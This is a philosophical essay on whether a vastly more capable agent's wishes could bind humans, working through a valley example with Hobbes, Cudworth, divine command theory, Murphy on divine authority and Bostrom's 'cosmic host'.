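# Whether We Ought to Defer to the Goals of a Vastly More Capable Agent

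## What it would mean for a superior agent's goals to bind us

Theologians have long asked why a god's will should count as law, and political philosophers have asked much the same about the will of a state. Behind both lies the more general question of whether the fact that a superior agent wants something could give people a duty to act accordingly. A *superior agent* here means one vastly more capable than humans at achieving its goals, such as a god, an advanced civilisation, the makers of a simulation or a superintelligent machine. The term implies nothing about whether the agent is good.

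A single example helps to keep the possible answers apart. A superior agent wants nobody to use a certain fertile valley, and the people who live nearby learn of this. They could farm the valley and would gain a good deal from it. Whether they ought to stay out seems to depend on the rest of the story, which could go in at least six ways:

- The agent knows of a danger: the slope above the valley is about to give way.
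- The agent will punish anyone who ploughs there.
- The agent made the people.
- The valley is the agent's home.
- The agent is wiser than the people about right and wrong, and has concluded that farming the valley would be wrong.
- The agent simply wants the valley empty.

In most of these versions, the villagers have some reason to stay out of the valley. It is much less clear that the agent has authority over them in any version. Having a reason to stay out is easy to confuse with being under the agent's authority, because either can keep the villagers out.

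### Reasons to comply, and authority

Edmund Flanigan, in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, recommends asking about reasons before asking about obligation, since the question about reasons is easier. The same order works here. The legal philosopher David Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law* (2011), describes several ways in which one agent can give another a reason to act. Sometimes the giver only points out a reason that already existed. For example, a friend might remind an angry professor that a scene will sour the atmosphere in the department. The professor already had that reason but was too furious to notice it. Likewise, the unstable slope in the valley was a reason to stay away before anybody mentioned it.

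In other cases the giver changes the facts so that a general reason the person already had now applies to something new. When a grocer raises the price of milk, her customers acquire a reason to buy less of it, but only because they already had a reason to save money. Enoch calls this triggering. The threat of punishment triggers a prudential reason for the villagers, one that rests on their own interests. In the version where the valley is the agent's home, the triggered reason is moral. People generally ought not to plough up somebody else's home, and the discovery that somebody lives in the valley brings it under that rule. A shepherd who lived there would have the same claim, so the claim doesn't depend on the agent's superiority.

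Requests seem to work differently. Enoch imagines asking a colleague to read a mediocre draft on a topic that does not interest her. His request gives her a reason to read it that she did not have before. He calls this robust reason-giving, and commands plausibly give reasons in the same way. On his analysis, the speaker intends to give the hearer a reason, makes that intention known, and intends the reason to depend on the hearer's recognising it. Threats do not depend on the speaker's intention in this way, since "I will kill you if you do that" gives the hearer no better reason than "he will kill you if you do that". If punishment is all that keeps the villagers out, a natural poison in the soil would keep them out just as well as a superior agent.

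Intentions alone are not enough, though. Enoch takes from David Estlund the case of a dictator's young son who "orders" a passer-by to do something. If the passer-by refuses, the father will fly into a rage and brutalise innocent people. The passer-by therefore has an obligation to do as the child says, but only because innocent people would otherwise suffer. The child has no authority over anyone, so even a *duty* to comply does not establish authority. Similarly, if the superior agent would flood a distant town if anyone entered the valley, the villagers would have a grave moral duty to stay out, but that duty would not give the agent authority over them.

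According to Enoch, a successful request differs from the child's order because the listener already had a reason, before anybody spoke, to do (within limits) what this sort of speaker asks. If he is right, much of the dispute about superior agents is about whether people have such a prior reason to do what a superior agent directs, and where it would come from. He notes that a divine command theorist, who identifies moral obligation with what God commands, can do without an earlier duty of obedience by saying that an obligation consists in God's having commanded the act. Enoch finds the parallel claim about ordinary requests utterly implausible, and it is hard to see how it could be more plausible for an agent distinguished only by its power.

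The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority is an expert, such as a doctor, whose judgement gives others reason to believe what the expert says. A practical authority can give others a duty by directing them to act. For example, a legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty they did not have before. In the danger version, the agent is at most a theoretical authority. A villager who ignores its warning is foolish, and if he takes his children along he also wrongs them, but he does not wrong the agent by disobeying it.

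Practical authority is distinct from two related notions, *de facto* authority and justified force. An agent has *de facto* authority when people generally obey it because they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that it has a right to their obedience. A god with a billion worshippers would have something like *de facto* authority even if no one owed it anything. An agent might also be justified in using force even if nobody has a duty to obey it. For example, it might be permitted to fence off a valley to protect children from a landslide, even though it could not have created a duty to stay out by announcing one.

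### Content-independent reasons

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that obedience means doing what someone says "because he tells you to do it". This kind of reason is *content-independent*, meaning that it depends on the person having given the instruction and not on what the instruction was. *In Defense of Content-Independence*, by N. P. Adams, illustrates the idea with a parent who sends a child to bed and, when the child asks why, replies "Because I told you to" rather than citing the benefits of sleep. Adams adds that the child would still have a duty to obey if the parent said "Eat your peas" instead, but not if a stranger said "Go to bed".

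Adams defines a reason that comes from a command as content-independent if changing what the command requires affects neither whether the person has a reason nor how strong it is. The content still determines what she has a reason to do, so the child has a reason to go to bed in one case and to eat peas in the other.

We can apply the same test to the versions of the valley case. Suppose the agent had wanted the villagers to stay off a safe hill, or to paint their doors blue. In the danger version, they would no longer have a reason to comply, because the hill is safe. They would have no reason in the home version either, because the agent does not live on the hill. If the agent made the villagers, and if making people gives the maker a claim on their obedience, then that claim should cover hills and doors too. The second condition is a big assumption, but making people is at least a candidate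 for a source of authority. The punishment version also passes the test, because the villagers have as much reason to paint their doors as to leave the valley if the penalty is the same. So content-independence is not sufficient for authority. The source must also have some standing, which the power to hurt people does not provide.

Wisdom is the difficult case. If farming the valley is wrong, its wrongness is the villagers' reason to stay out, and the agent has only informed them of it, as a doctor informs a patient of a disease. Yet they might reasonably believe the agent about hills and doors too, without checking its reasoning each time. Adams thinks that reasons for *belief* can also be content-independent, and that this helps explain expertise and testimony. The villagers could therefore trust the agent on all moral matters without owing it obedience.

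Obedience also depends on motive. In *What Is the Problem with Authority*, David Owens holds that a person obeys a command when she is moved by the obligation it imposes because of its source, rather than by some other merit of complying. A villager who is ordered to keep out of an area, and does so because she fears a landslide, complies with the order without obeying it.

Many theorists add that a command does more than supply one more reason to weigh against others. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authoritative directive gives its subjects a reason to act and also a reason to set aside certain competing considerations, which it replaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose instruction may displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not his objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Authority can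 thus be real but limited. John Locke, who based political authority on consent, denied that consent could ever empower a ruler to destroy or enslave his subjects. Similarly, a villager who accepts that the agent may close the valley can consistently deny that it may order her to burn down the next village.

### Directives, advice and goals

Deference means letting another's judgement or will replace one's own in deciding what to believe or do. Following an agent's directives is one form of it, trusting its advice is another, and the villagers could do either without the other. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), complained that people confuse command with counsel because the words "do this" serve for both. Someone who commands speaks "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Someone who counsels gives reasons drawn from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes concluded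 that a person can have an obligation to do what another commands, for instance after covenanting to obey, but never an obligation to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on himself. (If he covenants to follow the counsel, it turns into a command.)

Hobbes sorted scripture in the same way. He called "Kill not" a command because the reason to obey it comes from God's will, and "Sell all thou hast" counsel because the reason to follow it is the hearer's own treasure in heaven. So even a being with full authority to command may sometimes be giving advice, and villagers who hear a voice say "Stay out of the valley" would need to find out whether it was a command or advice.

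Wanting something is different from commanding or advising it. Kenneth Himma's *The Nature of Authority* (2024) lists telling subjects what to do among the defining features of authoritative guidance. If the villagers have only inferred the agent's wishes from its behaviour, they have no directive to obey, though they may still have some reason to respect those wishes. Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft on what humans might owe to far more powerful beings, gives the example of a shared sleeping compartment on a train where the other passengers have all asked to keep the window open. A traveller strong enough to shut it anyway has moral reason to leave it open. That seems right, and it does not require any passenger to have authority over another. But the passengers asked, and they have to sleep there. An agent that has said nothing, and has no stake in the valley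 beyond its preference, has a weaker claim.

Adopting an agent's goals goes much further than obeying or trusting it. A villager who merely follows the directive stays out of the valley, but one who has adopted the goal wants the valley empty, stops her neighbours from ploughing it, and goes on doing so after the agent has lost interest. Bostrom draws a related contrast for superintelligent machines. In the limiting case, a machine fully aligned with the wishes of more powerful beings would shut itself down if it judged that they would prefer it not to exist, whereas a machine that was merely a good citizen among them would respect common norms and keep some room for its own projects. Even a successful argument for obeying a superior agent about something may therefore give people no reason to share its goals.

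### What "more capable" runs together

Calling an agent more capable can suggest up to four advantages: power, factual knowledge, moral knowledge and good will. A superior agent by definition has the first and much of the second, since an agent that knew little about the world could not achieve much in it. It may lack the other two. The agent that threatens the villagers needs only power. The one that warns them of the landslide needs to know about slopes, and the one that is wiser about right and wrong needs moral knowledge, which expertise in geology does not by itself provide.

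Good will is a separate matter, because an agent could know exactly what it owes the villagers and not care. Bostrom expects superintelligences to recognise whatever reasons there are for respecting shared norms, but he thinks that where those reasons are moral, compliance may depend on having moral motives. Good will matters as much for advice as for commands. Hobbes made it the first condition of a good counsellor, ahead of experience, that his ends should not conflict with those of the person he advises. An agent that wanted the valley for itself would have a strong motive to invent a landslide, and its superior knowledge would make the lie more convincing.

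Greater wisdom does not obviously give an agent the standing to direct others. Himma, in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007), argues that being a better judge of what others have reason to do does not justify a person's authority over them.

### What there is to be wiser about

Whether an agent can know more than humans about right and wrong depends partly on what moral truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses "realism" broadly, for the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. It notes that some accounts also require moral facts to be independent of human thought and practice. This narrower sense is the useful one here.

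Moral realists in that sense hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. They can still disagree about whether farming the valley is wrong and whether the agent is better placed than the villagers to know.

Constructivists hold that the standpoint or reasoning of agents who value things determines what is morally true. For example, moral truth might depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. Constructivists leave open whether the superior agent is a party to the agreement about the valley, and whether better reasoning would give it more say than the villagers.

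Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or other framework. "It is wrong to farm the valley" could then be true by the agent's standards and false by the villagers', which leaves open whose standards the villagers should follow.

None of these views settles the question of authority, though some fit certain answers better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) summarizes the political philosopher John Rawls's constructivism as holding that nobody has privileged access to moral truth and that all have equal standing in reasoning about what to do. On that view, a superior agent would find it hard to claim special moral insight. A realist can still take the agent's state of mind into account. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that the moral status of an action usually depends in some way on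 mental phenomena such as intentions, pleasure and pain. If ploughing the valley would make the agent suffer, a realist can count that against ploughing, just as she would if the villagers' cattle suffered.

### Four kinds of superior agent

Bostrom mentions galactic-scale civilisations, simulators, superintelligences and divine beings. They differ in ways that bear directly on the valley.

In the monotheistic religions, God both creates people and communicates with them, so believers can appeal to having received his commands as well as to having been created by him. Whether such a being exists is disputed. Simulators, who would be running our world as a computer program, would also be creators. But none has made itself known, and Bostrom suggests that the purpose of a simulation might require its makers not to interfere. People in the simulation would then have no commands to follow and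 would have to guess what their makers wanted.

Advanced civilisations elsewhere did not create anyone on Earth. Bostrom thinks an infinite universe would contain infinitely many of them, though some regions might lie beyond the physical reach of any. Humans would infer their existence statistically and would hear nothing from most of them.

If creation confers authority, an argument that supports a god's claim over the valley would also support the villagers' claim over a superintelligent machine that humans had built. Such a machine could talk to the villagers at length, so they would not need to guess at its wishes. Whether it ever exists also depends on what people do, unlike the existence of a distant civilisation or a simulator.

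### The main positions

Philosophers and theologians would give the villagers different answers. Some hold that a superior will can create duties through the agent's power, its having made the people or its divinity. They face the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether an act is right because the gods want it or the gods want it because it is right. Bostrom thinks humans may have moral and prudential reason to respect the norms of a "cosmic host", the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of the cosmos. Some realists would tell the villagers to defer to the agent if it sees the moral facts more clearly than they do. Raz would ask whether the villagers would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the agent's directives than by relying on their own judgement. Wolff and other defenders of autonomy reply that people cannot hand over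 the responsibility for judging what they do. Those who stand by human interests and values say the villagers may care about their own harvest and children even if a far greater being would rather they did not. Purpose theorists, who hold that a life has meaning by fulfilling a purpose set by a higher being, could see the empty valley as giving the villagers' lives a point.

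## Authority from a superior will: power, creation and divine command

Suppose the superior agent tells the villagers to stay out of the valley, although it has no landslide to warn them about and does not live there. The oldest reasons given for obeying are facts about the agent: nobody can resist it, it made the villagers, or it is God. Each is meant to show that the agent's will creates a new duty.

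### Hobbes on irresistible power

Hobbes gives the answer from power in *Leviathan*, in the chapter *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*. He holds that God's right to rule comes from "irresistible power", and he rejects the gentler view that people owe God obedience out of gratitude for their creation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. By nature, before any agreements, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
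2. No human being can make good that right by force. People therefore have reason, for their own safety, to lay it down and set up a ruler by consent.
3. Someone whose power nobody could resist would have no such reason, since he could rule and defend everybody at his own discretion.
4. He would therefore keep the right that everyone else gives up.
5. God's power is irresistible, so God has the right to rule.

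Hobbes concludes from the Book of Job that God's power was enough to give him the right to afflict an innocent man. Job's friends infer from his misfortunes that he must have sinned, but God does not accuse Job of anything and asks him where he was "when I laid the foundations of the earth".

If the argument worked, it would work for any sufficiently powerful agent, because it does not require the agent to be good, wise or divine. But it does not establish a duty to obey. According to step 1, each of a hundred villagers has a right to rule the other ninety-nine. If a right to rule gave others a duty to obey, every villager would have to obey every other villager, even when their orders conflicted. So the right must be only a permission, meaning that someone who tries to rule the others does them no wrong. (Earlier in *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a right as a liberty to do something or refrain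 from it.) An irresistible agent keeps this permission when everybody else gives it up. If Hobbes is correct, the agent does no wrong by driving the villagers out of the valley, but it doesn't follow that they do wrong by returning.

Hobbes thinks reason requires the weak to honour the strong, from hope of benefit, fear of damage, and thankfulness for good already received. Hope and fear are prudential motives. Thankfulness is a more promising source of duty, but Hobbes declined to base God's right to rule on it.

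Hobbes also does not count everyone in God's power as God's subject. God's power extends to stones, plants and animals, but in Hobbes's view God reigns over them only metaphorically. To reign in the proper sense is to govern by words, with promises and threats, so God's subjects are only those who believe that he governs the world and has given them precepts. Atheists are "enemies", who remain in God's power without being his subjects. A villager who had never heard of the superior agent would be in much the same position. The power must also be irresistible. An agent far more powerful than humans might still have a rival of similar strength, and it would then have the same reason as anyone else to give up its claim to rule and come to terms.

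### Cudworth on the duty to obey

In *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, published long after his death, the Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth (1731) counted Hobbes among his opponents but found that the doctrine he opposed was much older. When Alexander the Great was grieving over a friend he had rashly killed, the philosopher Anaxarchus consoled him by saying that whatever the supreme power does is just.

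Cudworth's main objection is that a ruler cannot create a duty to obey him by commanding it. Suppose his first law is that everyone must obey his laws. If the people already had a duty to obey him, the law is pointless. If they didn't, the law cannot give them one, because they have no duty to obey that law either. The duty to obey must therefore exist before any law. The same argument applies to the villagers. If the agent tells them "You must do as I say", they can ask why they must do that, and a second command will not answer them.

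Cudworth explains how commands create duties by comparing them to promises. Lending a neighbour a cart is usually optional, but a person who has promised to lend it must do so. The promise brings the loan under an existing duty to keep faith, without altering morality. Likewise, a lawful ruler's command brings an optional act under an existing duty to obey lawful authority. Cudworth adds that the commander must be "rightly qualified", and that a commander who goes beyond the proper limits creates no duty.

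Cudworth believed that natural justice required creatures to obey their creator even before God had commanded anything. His objection shows only that the creator's *will* cannot be the whole explanation of this duty. Something else must qualify God to command, and anyone who claims the same standing for another superior agent has to say what qualifies that agent.

Enoch's divine command theorist, who identifies obligation with what God commands, escapes this objection because he needs no earlier duty. Mark Murphy points out in *Theological Voluntarism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) that a moral fact need not always rest on a further moral fact. An obligation might hold because God has commanded something and God's commands are necessarily connected to obligations. The villagers can still ask why obligation should be identical with one agent's commands rather than another's.

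### The Euthyphro dilemma

The question about piety and the gods in Plato's *Euthyphro* applies equally to duty and to any agent with views about the valley. Either the agent tells the villagers to stay out because farming there is already wrong, or farming there is wrong because the agent tells them to stay out.

If farming is already wrong, the agent's will did not create the villagers' duty, and its command is at most good evidence of it. Many theists have resisted this option because it seems to put a standard above God. René Descartes even held that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles because God willed it. Cudworth thought the fear of a higher standard was groundless. He argued that God's wisdom is as much God as God's will is, so a will that follows that wisdom does not submit to anything outside God. This answers the worry about God well, but it concedes that authority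 comes from wisdom and goodness rather than from will.

Suppose instead that farming is wrong only because the agent forbids it. According to Cudworth, William of Ockham held that an act is evil only insofar as God prohibits it. (Islamic theologians divided over much the same question.) Cudworth reports that some later writers concluded that God could command perjury or blasphemy, that he could justly condemn an innocent creature to eternal torment, and that loving God would be morally indifferent until he ordered it. Cudworth gave these writers some credit for stating openly what others with the same premises tried to hide.

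The arbitrariness objection to divine command theory is that if nothing is good or bad before God commands it, God can have no reason to command kindness and forbid cruelty. His choice would be arbitrary, and it is hard to believe that cruelty is wrong because of an arbitrary choice. It would also be hard to praise God for being good, since his goodness would consist in meeting a standard he had set for himself.

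Some kinds of arbitrariness are worse than others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murphy notes that a person's duties already depend on accidents, such as who her relatives are and what situations she is in. It would not be much worse if God had picked one day of rest over another for no special reason. Horrendous commands are a harder problem. Even if a defender shows that God could never command torture, critics reply that the theory still implies that torture *would* be obligatory if he did. God's command that Abraham sacrifice Isaac makes this worry hard to dismiss as contrived.

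Murphy gives several reasons why someone might still want to base duty on God's will. Moral demands seem to come from an impartial point of view, which Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. The universe has no point of view, but a God who loved everyone equally would have an impartial one. Morality also seems to outrank self-interest, and God could ensure that doing one's duty is never against one's interests. These arguments call for different kinds of agent. The first needs an agent that loves everyone equally. The second needs only an agent with enough power, but such an agent would give people only a prudential reason to do their duty.

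### Robert Adams and the commands of a loving God

The most influential modern defence of divine command theory comes from Robert Adams (not the N. P. Adams who wrote on content-independence). In 1973 he proposed that when Jews and Christians call an act "wrong", part of what they mean is that it is contrary to the commands of a loving God. One problem with this proposal is that a Christian and an atheist arguing about whether lying is wrong would mean different things by the word, and so might not really disagree.

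By 1979 Adams had changed his claim from one about the meaning of "wrong" to one about what wrongness is. His model was water, which people talked about for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it was H2O. Similarly, everyone who understands the word "wrong" knows that wrongness is a property of actions, that people generally oppose what they consider wrong, that an act's wrongness is a reason to oppose it, and that certain acts, such as torture for fun, are wrong. Adams thinks the property that best fits this description is being contrary to the commands of a loving God. This property is objective, and it matches most people's convictions about which acts are wrong, given what Christians believe God commands. If God communicates with people, it also explains how they come to know right from wrong.

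Adams applies this only to obligation and related concepts, such as wrongness and permissibility. In his view, things are good because they resemble God, and this depends on God's nature, not on anything God wills. Adams can therefore answer the Euthyphro question by saying that acts are obligatory because God commands them, but that God commands them for reasons, because he is benevolent and just. This means that his commands are not arbitrary and praise for his goodness is not empty. One might object that justice already concerns what people are required to do, so the account assumes obligations that exist before any command. A defender can reply that justice may be an excellent trait before anyone has an obligation to act justly. Similarly, a person can admire temperance and still wonder whether she has a duty to be temperate.

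Adams thinks that God must issue a command to create an obligation, and that an unexpressed wish is not enough. He regards obligation as social. An act is obligatory for a person, and not merely good, when someone in a relationship with her demands it. Adams says that games in which one party incurs guilt for failing to guess the other's wishes "are not nice games", and that they are no nicer if God is playing. Others think God's intentions can oblige people without a command. Murphy gives the example of a husband who leaves his wife to empty the dishwasher alone and makes the poor excuse that she never told him to help. Murphy also imagines Mary, whose community has no practice of commanding, so nobody can command her to do anything. It seems odd that God could not oblige her by letting her know what he intends her to do.

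This dispute is unresolved, and it would matter to people who could only infer what their simulators or some distant civilisation wanted. But the dishwasher case offers them limited guidance, because the husband is already married to someone who has claims on his help, and he knows the dishes need doing. People have no such history with an agent whose existence they have worked out from statistics.

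Adams's answer to the arbitrariness objection makes it harder to extend God's authority to other superior agents. Two equally powerful agents might both order the villagers out of the valley, one of them just and loving and the other indifferent. Adams admits that his theory is implausible unless God is benevolent and just, so it can't support the indifferent agent's authority. Even the loving agent would not automatically qualify. A very kind superintelligence might resemble God, but on Adams's theory its orders would still not create obligations in the way God's do.

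Some philosophers think Adams gave up more than he had to. Morton (2022), in *A Defense of Global Theological Voluntarism*, argues that a theory on which God's action explains *all* moral facts can avoid arbitrariness as well as Adams's does, though he does not claim that people should accept it. One defense of the theory is that God loves his creatures and wills what is good for each of them. That defense would not support the indifferent agent's authority either.

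Murphy asks Adams why obligation should depend on God's will if goodness and virtue do not. Adams replies that obligations involve someone who can hold people to account, but the villagers can hold each other to account for theft and cruelty without God. Saying that God is "so much more powerful and knowing than we puny creatures" doesn't help either, because those qualities would make God effective at keeping people in line without giving God the right to do it.

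### Creation, ownership and gratitude

Perhaps making people gives the maker the missing entitlement. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that human beings are God's workmanship and therefore his property, and concluded that they may not destroy themselves or one another. Similarly, a potter seems to own a jug she makes from her own clay, and God also made the clay.

Ownership is an odd basis for obedience. The potter's ownership of the jug gives her neighbours a duty not to take it, but it gives the jug no duties. Similarly, if the agent owned the villagers, other agents might have a duty to leave them alone, but we would need a further argument to show that the villagers had a duty to obey. Many societies have treated people as property, and hardly anyone now thinks that the slaves had a moral duty to obey.

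Parenthood makes the problem worse for Locke's argument, because parents create their children but do not own them. A defender can reply that God, unlike parents, designs people and understands how their bodies grow. That difference is real, and it might hold for simulators too. But a couple who chose all their daughter's genes would not own her any more than other parents own their children, so it is hard to see why better workmanship should make a person property.

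Gratitude has the advantage of being owed by the person who received the benefit. Murphy argues that gratitude requires people to be willing to benefit those who have freely benefited them. God already has everything else, but people can give him their obedience, which he would not otherwise have. Dodsworth (2011), in *Understanding Divine Authority*, doubts the principle. If he helps an overwhelmed friend pack up her house, he does it to relieve her of a burden. Her thanks are enough, and he would not want her to feel that she must repay him. Even when a benefactor is owed more than thanks, he usually cannot choose what form it takes. A surgeon who saves a villager's life is owed a great deal but cannot order her to sell her farm.

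In *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, the Christian philosopher Hadsell (2024) agrees that ownership, gratitude and the power to punish do not explain God's authority. He thinks parenthood does, and he bases parents' authority on their duties to their children. Someone who injures a pedestrian by careless driving has a duty to help her recover. Similarly, parents bring a helpless person into the world without her consent, so they have a duty to look after her. They cannot do this without the authority to choose her meals and take her to the doctor. Hadsell argues that because God is also a cause of each person's existence, God has a duty to enter into a relationship with everyone he creates. But God is holy and people are not, so he must first make them fit for that relationship, and to do this he needs the authority to give them commands.

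This account of creation is more attractive than Locke's. It starts from makers' duties to the people they create, and it gives makers only as much authority as those duties require. Simulators who made a world full of people and then ignored them would resemble what Hadsell calls "deadbeat dads". If the simulators ordered the villagers out of the valley for their own convenience, the argument would not support the order.

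In *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, Swan replies to Hadsell that parents lose the right to command their children as the children mature. A father may tell his young daughter to eat her vegetables and be home by nine. When she is forty, he may still worry about her, advise her and even plead with her, but he can't oblige her to do something just by telling her to. Hadsell answers that parental duties may last a lifetime, and that the task of making people holy certainly does. Swan thinks this confuses a continuing responsibility with a continuing right to command.

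Small children are subject to their parents because they can't yet understand and weigh reasons well enough to run their own lives, not because their parents do it better. A mother who reasons far better than her adult son does not regain authority over him. Swan grants that human abilities are incomparably low beside God's and still counts ordinary adults as mature. If maturity is a threshold in this way, a superior agent that claimed authority over humans because they are like children next to it would have to show that they fall below the threshold, and being far cleverer than they are does not show that.

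### Murphy on reasons to comply without authority

Murphy rejects even the common assumption that if God exists, everyone has a duty to obey him. In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), he argues that none of the usual arguments for this duty succeed, including those that appeal to God's perfection.

His case depends on a strict notion of practical authority, on which the command itself must be part of the reason to act. Suppose a small community has fairly agreed to obey its council on public matters, and the council decrees that everyone must drive on the right. The decree is part of each driver's reason for keeping right, together with the agreement and the duty to honour it. If a perfect God tells the villagers to leave the valley, they can be sure that they have most reason to leave, but they could be just as sure if God were only a theoretical authority.

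Murphy accepts that everyone has decisive reason to comply with God's directives. He denies that it follows that God has authority over everyone. God's knowledge, power and goodness explain why following his directives is always wise, but they do not explain how a command could create a new duty. Nor does a perfect being seem to lack any knowledge, power or kindness if some people have no duty to obey it. Murphy also stresses that humans are "in large measure self-directing": they can find out what reasons they have, assess them, and decide what to do. (James Rachels used a related thought about autonomy to argue against worship.)

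Murphy argues that people give God authority over them by submitting to him, much as a drill sergeant's orders bind recruits who have joined up but not civilians. Unlike joining the army, submitting to God is something reason requires, and Murphy says that those who refuse are guilty of "the deepest unreasonableness". He therefore allows that God's authority is universal "loosely speaking", though strictly speaking it is not.

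Submission is meant to settle questions that general principles leave open. The principle that one ought not to drink to excess, for example, leaves open how much is too much. A man might decide to let his wife set the limit. Murphy holds that rational people stand by their decisions until they have adequate reason to revisit them, so the man now has a reason to stop drinking when his wife tells him to. Someone who submits to God lets God settle such questions in every part of their life.

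Dodsworth thinks this kind of submission is too weak to create authority. Suppose he decides each morning to dress however the television meteorologist recommends. One hot, muggy day, she recommends a winter parka for fun, and he stops following her advice. Someone could accuse him of inconsistency, but the meteorologist has no special right to complain, because his private decision never gave her authority over his clothes. A real authority can hold people to account. A sergeant can discipline her troops for disobeying, and God is traditionally thought to have a similar standing.

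In the biblical account of Sinai, God states his terms through Moses, and the people reply that they will do everything he has said. Swan, who largely sides with Murphy, takes this covenant as his model. Unlike a private decision, a covenant is a public relationship in which both parties can hold each other to the terms, and later generations renewed this one. Israel's dietary laws did not apply to the surrounding peoples, who had made no such agreement. Hobbes had also distinguished God's rule over Israel by pact from his rule by nature, and he applied the saying that it is better to obey God than man only to rule by pact.

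Theists who want more than this have several replies. *Divine authority and the virtue of religion* (2019), a Thomistic response to Murphy, develops an argument from justice that Murphy mentioned but did not examine. Dodsworth appeals to love. His mother dislikes the hymn "Amazing Grace" and does not want it at her funeral. She won't hear it, but leaving it out is one of the few ways he will still have to express his love for her. Similarly, he argues, a Christian who already loves God and understands how much God loves him would betray that relationship by refusing to submit, and so is morally obligated to submit. This repairs a weak point in Murphy's account, which made refusing look more like a mistake in reasoning than a moral wrong. But the argument does not apply to those who do not love God, and Dodsworth concedes that even a Christian who wrongly refuses to submit may not be obligated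 to obey.

Alexander Pruss offers a bolder reply. He agrees that knowing what is best would give God only the authority of an expert, but he holds that loving God partly consists in obeying him, so anyone obligated to love God is also obligated to obey him. Murphy's opponents should probably prefer this argument because it does not require anyone's consent. Murphy could resist its two premises, that everyone owes God love and that such love includes obedience. Love between adults does not usually include obedience, so the second premise must depend on something special about God. The first is easiest to believe of a being that is perfectly good and loves everyone it has made. The villagers have no comparable reason to think they owe love to an agent that has shown them only that it is strong and wants the valley empty.

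## Norms set by the most powerful civilisations: Bostrom's cosmic host

So far the villagers have dealt with a single agent that wants their valley empty. Suppose instead that they work out, without being told, that there must be kingdoms across the sea, far older and stronger than their village, and that these kingdoms probably share rules about how people may use land. Perhaps the villagers have some reason to follow those rules, or at least their best guess at them. Bostrom thinks humanity may well be in this position with respect to the whole cosmos, and that we would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect the rules.

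Bostrom makes the case in two unfinished drafts. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), labelled version 0.9, gives an account of morality in numbered notes. The 2024 draft on AI creation, version 0.5, is a bullet-point outline in which he hedges many claims with "may" or "presumably".

### Why a cosmic host probably exists

The cosmic host consists of the beings whose preferences dominate at the scale of the cosmos, possibly including beings in other universes. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because any one of several quite different conditions would be enough for there to be one.

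One possible host is whoever is running our simulation, if we live in one. Bostrom's simulation argument holds that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a far more advanced stage, civilisations at that stage almost never simulate their own history, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The universe may also be infinite, or at least so large that advanced civilisations almost certainly exist somewhere in it, though Bostrom is much less confident that any exist in the part we can observe. Some theories in physics also imply a vast number of other universes. A powerful god would count as a host too, and so would superintelligences that humans build later.

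The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, is a harder case. Bostrom imagines a fair quantum coin toss that determines whether a simulator arises, who would create vast numbers of people like us. If only one outcome happens, the chance that we live in a simulation is about a half. If both happen, the simulated people certainly exist. Suppose their branch contains a thousand of them for every original person, and each branch has a weight of one half. The simulated people then have a total weight of 500, against 1 for the originals in the two branches together, so someone who could be any of these people should be more than 99% confident of living in a simulation. But the expected number of simulated people is the same whether one outcome happens or both do, so Bostrom thinks the many-worlds view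 may make a host more probable without changing what an impartial person should do.

Having several routes to a host makes the general claim easy to believe. If four independent routes each had a 30% chance of being real, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But that figure would apply only to the existence of *some* host. A god, a simulator and a distant civilisation might want very different things from us, and we can't follow a host's norms without some idea of what sort of host it is. The religious transhumanist Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, rewrites Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host" and finds them congenial. The substitution is easy because Bostrom's definition mentions only dominance, leaving out the love and justice that Robert Adams thought God needed before his commands could oblige anyone.

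### How the host's wishes could reach us

Even a dominant host might be too far away to control us, or might choose not to. Bostrom gives the example of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject a serum that would guarantee it, but they might think this disrespectful of the child's autonomy and just go on hoping. Similarly, the host could have wishes about what we do without making us do it.

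The host might care about us for our own sake, or because of how its members deal with each other. For instance, one kingdom might want the villagers to leave the valley alone because a second kingdom will predict what the villagers do and treat the first kingdom better if they leave the valley alone.

Predictions could also give the host influence over places it can't reach. Suppose the villagers care how people treat cattle, even in distant countries. A kingdom that could predict the villagers' behaviour might treat its own cattle well if and only if it expected them to keep its rules. The villagers would then have some reason to keep those rules, even if they and the kingdom had never communicated. The strength of this reason depends on how good the predictions are and on whether people should consider what their choices indicate as well as what they cause, which is disputed in decision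 theory. More simply, people who are out of reach now may come within reach later, by meeting a more advanced civilisation or building a superintelligence that joins the host.

This doesn't require the members of the host to agree, and Bostrom allows that they might work against one another. He describes two ways they could come to share norms, meaning something like cooperative rules that persist because members keep following them. First, similar pressures might lead them to the same preferences. For example, advanced societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might come to hold the same values. Second, members with different aims might cooperate, just as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

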